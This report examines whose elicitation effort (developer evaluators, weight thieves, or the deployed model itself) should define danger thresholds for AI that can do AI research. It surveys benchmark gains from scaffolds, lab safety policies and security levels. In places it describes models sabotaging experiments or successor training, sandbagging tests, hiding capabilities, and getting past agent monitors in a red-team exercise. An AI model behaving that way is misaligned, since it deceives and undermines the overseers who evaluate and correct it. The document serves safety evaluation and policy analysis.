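# Whose elicitation effort should define the danger threshold for research-capable AI

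## Why a model's capability depends on who is drawing it out

Elicitation is the work people do on or around a trained AI model to bring out what it can do, such as writing better instructions, connecting it to tools, training it a little further or letting it run for longer. It matters for safety because a danger threshold is the test score above which people judge a model too dangerous to use under given precautions, and a model's score depends on how hard the testers worked. This problem is most awkward for research-capable AI, meaning models that can do a substantial share of AI research, including alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend). The skills that could let such models help make later ones safe could also make the models themselves dangerous.

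Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025, scored very differently on the same test depending on who ran it and in what software. A Princeton group tested it on *CORE-Bench Hard*, where the model receives the code behind a published scientific paper, installs whatever the code needs, runs it and answers questions about the results. The group's results page, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, lists a score of 33% in the group's general-purpose software and 42% in software the group had built for this test. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, where it scored 78% at about half the cost of the 42% run. The group's announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, gives a final figure of 95%, but the increase from 78% came from correcting grading errors rather than from better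 elicitation.

Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at reproducing scientific papers 42% of the time in one setup and 78% in another. Both figures are valid measurements of the same model, so whether it can reproduce papers depends on who set it up and what they gave it.

In 2026, a developer and an outside tester both found that a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from ARC Prize, depended heavily on the software used to run the test. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history as a game went on. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the history instead raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize later tested a newer OpenAI model, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on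 ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% with the plain software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize uses the plain software so that every company's model is tested under the same minimal conditions. This makes comparisons between models fair, but it is a poor way to find the most a model can do.

Outsiders sometimes get more out of a model than its developer does. The Princeton group leans toward expecting developers to do better, since a company can train a model to work well with its own tools. But the older Claude Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than in the group's software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, completed all the levels inside software from Nvidia, an outside company.

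### What elicitation consists of

The cheapest technique is prompting, which changes only the text the model receives. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which researchers showed a model a few examples of step-by-step reasoning before asking it arithmetic questions. The examples improved a model with 62 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) more than switching to a version with 540 billion would have.

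A scaffold, such as Claude Code, is software that gives a model tools, memory, retries or copies of itself. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on the same general-assistant tasks, which involve browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acts and then looks at the result. Another split the work among a planner, a worker and a reviewer, with the same model in each role. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures halves the gap to 14. The simple loop also had a slightly different set of tools, so the scaffold's structure may not account for all of the difference. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds,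 but on the harder tasks the strongest Anthropic model gained the most.

Better-known scaffolds do not always help. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, compared its own default scaffolds with Claude Code and with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither commercial tool seemed to do better. One of the two models in the comparison was Claude Opus 4.5, whose score Claude Code had nearly doubled at Princeton. Most likely, METR's scaffolds already suited the model and Princeton's did not. A gain from elicitation always depends on the starting setup, and a large gain may mostly reflect a poor first test. Under-elicitation means testing with so little effort that the measured capability is too low.

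Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself by training it on a chosen kind of task. In an example from Davidson and colleagues' review, OpenAI taught GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser by training it on about 6,000 recordings of people doing so. This extra training took roughly 0.01% of the computing power used to train the original model.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" for training that makes a model more reliable at things already within its reach, and "creation" for training that extends that reach. The distinction helps in estimating how much data and effort a gain will need. It matters less for a danger threshold, because a model that someone has taught to do something harmful is as dangerous as one that could always do it. "Elicitation" here therefore covers both.

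Tests can miss some of a model's abilities because the model refuses to use them. Developers train their released models to refuse harmful requests, and on a test of breaking into a computer system, for example, a refusal and an inability both score zero. Testers get around this with a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse. The difference between its score and the released version's score is the capability that refusals hid, and anyone who removes the refusals can use it.

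The last technique is to let the model work for longer. Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and most tests cap how many a model may use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lifted those caps on its hacking exercises. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model succeeded 80% of the time on exercises that take a skilled person about 40 minutes when it could use 2.5 million tokens, and on exercises that take about four hours when it could use 50 million. No model finished the 20-hour simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who set a lower cap would have recorded a failure and might have called it a limit of the model.

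More time does not help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
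| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains differ widely between models, which the averages don't show, and a small gain can mean that the usual budget was already large, as it was for SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was about 15 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right and about 8 when it did not. AISI's explanation is that extra running time helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying out an attack. If that holds up, longer running could improve a model's ability to break into systems more than its ability to do alignment research, much of which has no quick test of whether an answer is right.

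### Putting the gains on one scale

Twelve points on a mathematics test and three extra hours of hacking are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit in December 2023, the compute-equivalent gain, which converts an improvement into the extra training that would have produced it. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing power $C$, and the model scores $p$ on some test. Someone then adds a scaffold or a round of fine-tuning, and the score rises to $p^*$. Now estimate $C'$, the computing power the developer would have needed to train a model that reaches $p^*$ with no such help. The gain is

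$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

A value of 5 means that the enhancement did as much for that test score as five times the training would have done.

Toolformer is a small model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. On those tests, the fine-tuning was therefore equivalent to increasing the model's training compute more than 20-fold, yet it used only about 0.1% as much computing power as the original training. Toolformer also had access to a translation system but became no better at translating, so the fine-tuning provided roughly no gain there.

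Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5 on the tests their inventors used, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind GPT-4 cost $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000 and a hundredth of a percent is $5,000, so people who could never afford to train a leading model could afford to improve one. They recommend a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one that looks dangerous today, because somebody will probably raise the model's capability after release.

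These figures are now out of date, and they were rough to begin with. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other people's published results, often with only two or three models to compare. Inventors may also have picked tests that favored their own techniques. On one mathematics test, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million, which Davidson and colleagues treated as a sign that the extrapolation had broken down. The measure also fails when a scaffold lets a model do something the bare model cannot do at all, such as operate laboratory equipment, because no amount of extra training would produce the same gain.

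A newer estimate covers reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, written almost a year after OpenAI introduced the first such model, puts the gain at around 10, with a range from 1 to 100 depending on the test and the pair of models. Epoch AI could separate the effects of the special training and the longer thinking in only one model family, where they contributed about equally. It calls its method suspicious in several respects, including that it had to guess which older model each reasoning model was developed from.

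These numbers don't measure how much a determined person could improve a leading model today. Step-by-step reasoning and tool use were add-ons in 2023, but developers now train both into their models before release, so nobody can add them a second time. Davidson and colleagues had already found that step-by-step prompting helped more recent models less. Starace's scaffold results are a reason to doubt that the remaining gap will close by itself. As in 2023, improving a model still costs far less than training one, and the size of the improvement varies enormously with the task.

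### The band between useful and dangerous

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why people would want to run a model that is close to dangerous. He argues for using AI labour to make AI safer, above all by automating alignment research, and describes a "sweet spot" of capability where this would work best. In this sweet spot, AI systems are capable enough to radically improve humanity's ability to develop AI safely, judge its risks and hold back when necessary, provided that the people in charge can elicit those abilities. The systems also do not have the option of disempowering humanity, given people's efforts to prevent it, which Carlsmith calls countermeasures.

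On a standard test, the sweet spot is a range of scores, which this report calls the usable band. Its lower edge is the score at which a model becomes useful for alignment research, and its upper edge is the danger threshold. Carlsmith judges danger with the countermeasures in place, so better monitoring or stronger computer security raises the danger threshold. AI systems inside the band could help build both.

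Carlsmith does not think it clear that humanity will benefit from a sweet spot, "and especially not, for long". The sweet spot might not exist, because AI systems might gain the power to take over by the time they become useful enough, or even earlier. Progress might also be so fast that developers pass through the sweet spot before they can do much with it. Or it might be wide enough, but nobody might manage to get useful safety work out of the models in it.

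Carlsmith mentions elicitation by name in only one of his two conditions. Usefulness depends on whether the relevant people can draw out a model's abilities, but he doesn't specify who is drawing them out in the danger condition. A commenter named John asked under the essay whose danger line Carlsmith meant, since different actors have different ones. Carlsmith replied that he had chosen a simple picture over a more complicated one. That is reasonable for an essay on strategy, but anyone applying a threshold to an actual model needs to know who is doing the eliciting, because the more capability an actor can add to a model, the lower the test score at which the model becomes dangerous in that actor's hands.

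The missing detail is the reference actor, the person, group or system whose elicitation the threshold assumes. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that people who might misuse a model differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. For research-capable AI, there are three serious candidates for the reference actor.

The developer's own evaluators know the model best and can test a helpful-only version of it, but they have limited time and mainly stand in for whoever might cause harm later.

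Outsiders who steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or have permission to fine-tune it can keep improving it long after the developer's tests have ended. They might also misuse the model, a danger that Carlsmith's condition leaves out.

A deployed model can draw out its own capability by writing its own tools and perhaps by using any computing power it can access beyond what its task needs. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code while it played, the model built search programs and planners for individual games. How much this adds is less clear. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a small model gained something from a scaffold it wrote itself, but much more from scaffolds written by stronger models.

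Each of the three could bring the same model, with the same standard test score, to a different level of capability. Which of them should the danger threshold be based on, and how much of the usable band would that leave?

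## Whose effort current safety policies assume

Testing a model always takes some amount of effort, so regulators and AI companies have already had to choose reference actors, sometimes without naming them. The European Union's choice is in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter dates from July 2025. Companies can follow the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Three leading companies also have voluntary policies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks like these have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, so their wording matters outside the companies too.

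| Document | Whose elicitation the capability tests assume | What counts as a dangerous ability to do AI research |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Realistic misusers, and the people who will use the model normally | Each company sets its own risk levels |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Realistic attackers | Fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, or dramatically speeding up the scaling of AI |
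| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Nobody in particular | Replacing all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI's framework, version 2 (April 2025) | The adversary in OpenAI's own threat model | Helping as much as a capable engineer assigned to every researcher ("High"), or fully automating AI research ("Critical") |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Whoever is likely to build systems with the model | Substantially speeding up AI progress, or automating any Google team that improves AI at comparable cost |

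### Matching the attacker or matching the user

The EU Code is the most explicit of these documents about elicitation. Its Appendix 3.2 requires testers to use state-of-the-art techniques, which can include fine-tuning, scaffolds and more running time. These techniques must at least match what the relevant misusers could realistically do with the model. They must also match the model's expected use, including the tools and scaffolds that its developer plans to give it or that similar models already have.

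A company has to meet both requirements, so it must test as hard as the more demanding one requires. For a model sold as a programming agent, that may well be the one based on ordinary use, since the developer probably gives the model better tools than most criminals could build. For a model whose weights anyone can download, it is more likely to be the one based on misusers, who can fine-tune the model.

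The Code lets companies decide who the misuser is. Under Measure 2.2, they write their own scenarios for each serious risk, and the relevant misuser is whoever appears in those scenarios. A company that imagines a lone amateur can therefore test less thoroughly than one that imagines a government laboratory. The scenarios must be "appropriate", which gives a regulator some grounds to object but no fixed standard to cite.

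Expected use also covers only the tools that people plan to connect to a model, not those a deployed agent might write halfway through a job. One of the Code's introductory recitals comes closer to covering these. In it, companies that sign the Code recognise that risk assessment should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around a model and the computing resources available while it runs. That would include spare compute if a company can foresee that the agent will be able to reach it.

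Anthropic's 2023 policy called for using 1% of compute for elicitation, more than the fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' review typically used. It also called for a sixfold buffer of further scaling between a tested model and the danger threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these numbers with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, along with informal estimates of how much further research would improve the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer.

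Anthropic had also struggled to comply with the older rules. Its public log of policy changes includes an October 2024 admission that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step and keeping the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still based the required elicitation effort on what a realistic attacker could do. Testers had to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for such attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model on dangerous tasks. They had to assume that someone might steal the weights or jailbreak the model, meaning get it to ignore its restrictions. They therefore had to test a helpful-only model and consider what attackers could gain from scaffolds,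 fine-tuning and expert prompting.

Version 3.4 no longer contains this requirement. The word "elicitation" appears only in the list of past changes at the end. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evaluations and their results, but it doesn't specify whose abilities its evaluators should match. The evaluators may be testing at least as thoroughly as before, but an outsider who thinks a test was too weak can no longer cite a requirement in the policy that the test failed to meet.

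Anthropic still names actors in version 3.4, mostly in its thresholds and in the safety arguments it wants developers to make. In an appendix, it explains that it now prefers to focus on what a developer should argue and which actors the argument should address. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the threshold depends on whether a "well-resourced team" could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programs. Anthropic adds that it is focusing on teams that would be realistic for actual threat actors.

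This footnote comes close to defining a reference actor. It covers money and scientific training, but not skill at eliciting capability from AI models. A tester could use it to decide what kind of people to recruit for a trial. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic assumes people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. It gives no such description for AI research.

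Anthropic compares its own testers with outsiders when it tests its safeguards. It pays members of the public who find jailbreaks, and it set a goal of finding at least as much through internal testing as all of those participants together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with public bounties on the filters that block help with biological weapons. But this standard measures how well testers can get around restrictions, and a thief who has the weights can remove many restrictions and then improve the model further.

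OpenAI also ties its tests to an adversary. For each area of risk, it keeps a threat model that describes who could cause severe harm and how, and its tests should approximate everything that adversary could get the model to do. Testers therefore use a version that almost never refuses, the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds. They adjust their methods to the access they expect an adversary to have, and fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. Matching the tests to expected access makes sense while a model stays on OpenAI's own servers, but someone who steals the model can use fine-tuning that the tests may have left out.

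An adversary is also an odd reference actor for AI research. The framework covers "AI self-improvement" alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. An attacker might well want help with a weapon or a cyberattack, but it is less clear who the adversary would be when the people drawing out the capability are OpenAI's own employees, using one model to build the next.

OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra, "with the right tools and access", can break into a wide range of hardened systems by discovering weaknesses nobody knew about and writing the attacks itself, and that it needs no step-by-step human direction to do so. This description of the danger barely involves a human attacker. The standard assumes that someone has equipped the model well and then left it to work, which is close to treating the deployed agent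 as the reference actor.

Google DeepMind's approach is closer to the expected-use half of the EU standard. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, evaluators give the model scaffolds and other additions so that their tests cover the systems people are likely to build with it, not just the bare model. The approach gives less guidance about an unusually skilled attacker, whose system might be very different from a normal product.

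### Who should be unable to steal the model

The EU Code's glossary describes an attacker more precisely, under "non-state external threats". The entry covers groups comparable to about ten experienced security professionals who work on one operation for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. It helps set a security goal that requires companies to protect their models against theft by such groups, among other threats. It does not describe the misuser that Appendix 3.2 leaves undefined, though the two are easy to confuse.

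The figures closely follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND researchers described five security levels by the strongest attack that each should be able to withstand:

| Security level | Attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
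| SL3 | Organised criminals, or insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies on a standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The best state agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

All of these numbers describe the break-in. They do not limit what the attackers, or anyone they sell the model to, could spend on it afterward. Skill at stealing a model also need not come with skill at improving it. A criminal group might be excellent at breaking into networks but know little about fine-tuning, while a university laboratory might be the reverse. A security level therefore helps estimate who might obtain the weights, but setting a danger threshold also requires estimating how much those people could improve the model's capabilities.

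Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Under this recommendation, a developer should be able to argue that no user or team, explicitly including teams backed by top-tier states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing the weights. These two requirements are in some tension, because RAND designed SL4 to withstand a leading state's standard operations and reserved SL5 for thefts that the state treats as a top priority. A government seems likely to give that priority to stealing a model that could automate AI research.

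Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry but does not promise to follow the recommendation if other companies don't. Its own plan includes ambitious security projects to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers, but does not guarantee that these projects will succeed.

Under the recommendation, developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers, except those bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies or governments subject to such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. This exemption is sensible enough, since a rival that must take the same precautions is less dangerous with a stolen model than one that doesn't have to.

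The exemption makes the reference actor depend partly on politics. If the strongest states joined an enforceable agreement, the most capable attackers would no longer count, even though their skills had not changed. A weaker group outside the agreement would then determine how much security a developer needs. That might be acceptable while the agreement holds, but a government that later left would keep any weights it had taken in the meantime.

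Insiders get much more attention in version 3.4 than they did before. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covered. For AI research, the company now recommends precautions that would work even against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. Developers should account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than public products, and for the possibility that an employee modifies a model without permission. Such an insider could have the evaluators' knowledge of the model and an outsider's motives, and may already have access to the equipment for fine-tuning it.

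### Research thresholds that measure a company's speed

The thresholds that companies use for AI research mostly concern what happens when a developer uses its models to build better ones, and they are not scores on a standard test.

Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. This threshold describes what models can do, although nobody could check it with an ordinary test.

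The threshold would also be met by a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which means making as much progress in one year as Anthropic would otherwise see in two. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by $g$, then two normal years multiply it by $g^2$, and the threshold is

$$\text{progress in one year} = g^2.$$

In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined yearly gain of $g = 3 \times 3 = 9$ times. Doubling the rate of progress would mean a gain of about $9^2 = 81$ times in a single year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, which wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

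The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to produce still greater acceleration if it continues.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without advanced AI tools. Its reason was that other causes might keep holding progress back. The threshold is therefore far from a measure of any single model. A model could do a very large amount of valuable research, and be very useful to a thief, without crossing it.

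In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its danger threshold for AI research without identifying a model that had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. One day earlier, Anthropic had published a document on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, in which it said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

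Outside experts had been arguing about whether earlier models had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's definition that it had been crossed.

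Better elicitation of the July models would not have settled this argument, which was about how fast progress had been before, how fast it was now and how much of the difference came from AI. Readers outside Anthropic have trouble judging any of these. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

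OpenAI's thresholds also concern research speed. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. Signs of it would be a superhuman research scientist in software, or improvement by a whole model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not given a criterion for "superhuman research-scientist" and that the company certifies its own thresholds.

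The speeds are not directly comparable, since Anthropic tracks overall capability and OpenAI tracks the time between model generations. Still, a fivefold speed-up is a much higher bar than a twofold one. Two companies with identical models and rates of progress could disagree about whether AI research had become critically dangerous.

Google DeepMind's lower threshold is similar in kind. It applies when people have used a model to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates. The upper threshold, automating the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, concerns the model's ability more directly, but it still uses Google's teams and costs as the comparison.

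In each case, the implied reference actor is the developer's whole research organisation, which elicits more from a model than the small group of evaluators who test it before release. Thousands of employees may use the model every day for months, with internal tools, large amounts of computing power and a strong incentive to find out what it does well. The organisation is also an unusual elicitor because its results depend heavily on its other resources. The same weights could double the pace of progress at a company with plenty of chips but barely change it at a company with few.

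### Safeguards aimed at somebody else

These thresholds measure the developer's own use, but the accompanying precautions mostly target other actors. Once a model can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends strong arguments that outsiders cannot misuse or steal it, that insiders cannot abuse it, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI requires stronger security for a model at its High level for self-improvement, mainly to make theft harder. By contrast, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that High ratings for biology and cyberattacks also require safeguards against misuse for external releases.

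There is a good argument for this approach. Anthropic explains that faster AI research could make all the other dangers it tracks develop very quickly. On that view, the threshold serves as a warning. Research speed need not show exactly what a thief or a misaligned model could do, as long as the company can use it to judge when to strengthen its defences against everyone.

However, a threshold based on the developer's research speed could be crossed too late or too early. It would be too late if a thief could already fine-tune a stolen model for some harmful purpose while the developer's research was progressing at its usual pace, or if a model learned to sabotage experiments before it made research much faster. It would be too early if a company doubled its pace with many narrow models, none of which was especially dangerous by itself.

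Anthropic has recognised part of this problem since at least May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard. It defined the lower of its two AI research thresholds by whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job. But it explained that the threats associated with this threshold generally did not depend on stolen weights, and instead involved AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company on their own.

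In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It had already decided to write sabotage reports for its most capable new models instead of relying only on that judgement.

Version 3.4 now treats sabotage separately. Its threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" applies when people rely heavily on a system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceptively. The system does not have to speed up research. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where models could interfere with the training of their successors or with evidence about their safety.

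This threshold comes closer than the others to treating the deployed agent as the reference actor for research-capable AI, since its definition includes access and autonomy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its main argument about such systems by claiming that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists as a limitation that those capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. If a model is hiding what it can do, what evaluators elicit may be a poor guide to what the model could elicit from itself.

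OpenAI was slower to set thresholds for what a model might do on its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company put autonomous replication, bypassing safety mechanisms and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) in a separate group of "research categories". OpenAI did not yet understand these areas, or could not yet test them, well enough to track them as it tracked weapons and cyberattacks.

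That began to change in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI responded by working to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

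In November, OpenAI set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026), OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Research systems must be able to stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These precautions make sense if the concern is a model that is still in training and might use whatever computers it can reach. They would do little against a foreign government that had already copied the weights.

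Anthropic may more clearly separate the speed of research from the danger of individual models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a new policy framework on the pace of AI development, alongside its safeguards for specific models. A threshold for the pace of research could then continue to assume the effort of the developer's own organisation, while a threshold for a particular model would have to specify whether it assumes the effort of the developer's evaluators, a thief or the model itself.

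## The developer's own evaluators as the reference

A developer's evaluators measure its models' dangerous capabilities, and nobody expects them to misuse the models. The developer can use their score to judge safety only if nobody more dangerous could get a higher one. Basing a danger threshold on the evaluators' effort therefore assumes that they do at least as well as whoever they stand in for, whether a person or the model itself.

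### When testers can stand in for an attacker

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, says a capability evaluation should produce an upper bound on the harm a particular model could do in a particular deployment, measured, for example, by how many backdoors (hidden ways into a system) it could slip into a company's code each month. Evaluators build a practice task that resembles the real one, get the best performance they can out of the model, and use the result to estimate how much harm it could do in real use. If they elicit too little of the model's ability, the estimate will be too low, however realistic the task was.

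Clymer distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a person could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do by itself if something in real use sets off behaviour that never appeared in the tests, for instance because the model was sandbagging. Both use much the same techniques, and both need what Clymer calls a bounding adversary, a stand-in at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces. To bound a human attacker, a company uses a red team, meaning testers who play the attacker. To bound the model, it can build a test version that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly might.

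METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, to test the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. The researcher got past the monitors with modest effort. But Anthropic would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored their notes and brainstorming, the nearest human equivalent of a model's written reasoning. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat.

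For human attackers, Clymer's test compares their labour and skill with the red team's. Suppose a red team consists of 100 full-time contractors, and the company is worried about terrorists who act alone. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists combined, and its members are probably more skilled. If the team can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either. New techniques don't change this comparison much, because the team can read the same published research as the terrorists.

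The developer's evaluators fail as a reference when a company publishes a model's weights, because everyone who does machine-learning research can then work on the model and will go on inventing methods for years after the tests have ended. No company could assemble a team as capable as that whole community. While the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, evaluators can rerun their tests as methods improve, and the company can restrict the model if its score rises too far. If the weights are stolen, evaluators can still rerun the tests, but the company cannot take the model back.

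### Access, budgets and short trials

A developer's own evaluators know the model better than almost anyone and can use versions of it that customers never see. Even METR, an outside organisation, got much of this knowledge and access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" version of the model, its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software for outside assessors (METR, 2026). OpenAI's own evaluators work for the same company as the people who wrote that guide.

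The developer's evaluators also know exactly how much effort they put in, which nobody knows about a criminal group. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests of AI research ability, Google reported budgets of 43 runs of 45 minutes each and 16 runs of two hours each. Both come to about 32 hours, so Google was trading off the number of attempts against their length. Another team could repeat the procedure on the next model, or double the budget and see whether the score changes. A danger threshold needs a repeatable procedure like this to mean the same thing from one model to the next.

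Those budgets appear in a comparison that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published in December 2025 as part of its AI Safety Index. It set eight companies' published reports against the EU Code's rule on matching misusers and expected use:

| Company and model | Elicitation reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extra running time, scaffolds, tools and prompts revised after failures; a helpful-only model for weapons tests |
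| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Repeated attempts and tools; also helpful-only models, scaffolds and prompting, without saying in which tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds, tools, prompting and up to 50 attempts at a task |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | None |

These models are now old, and a company may do more than it publishes. Even so, outsiders could not have compared labour and skill for five of the eight companies, because they did not know what the labour was. The better reports also had gaps on research-capable AI. Anthropic's entry lists techniques for weapons, hacking and alignment tests but none for tests of AI research ability. No entry clearly describes fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task itself, although OpenAI had done this with gpt-oss before publishing that model's weights.

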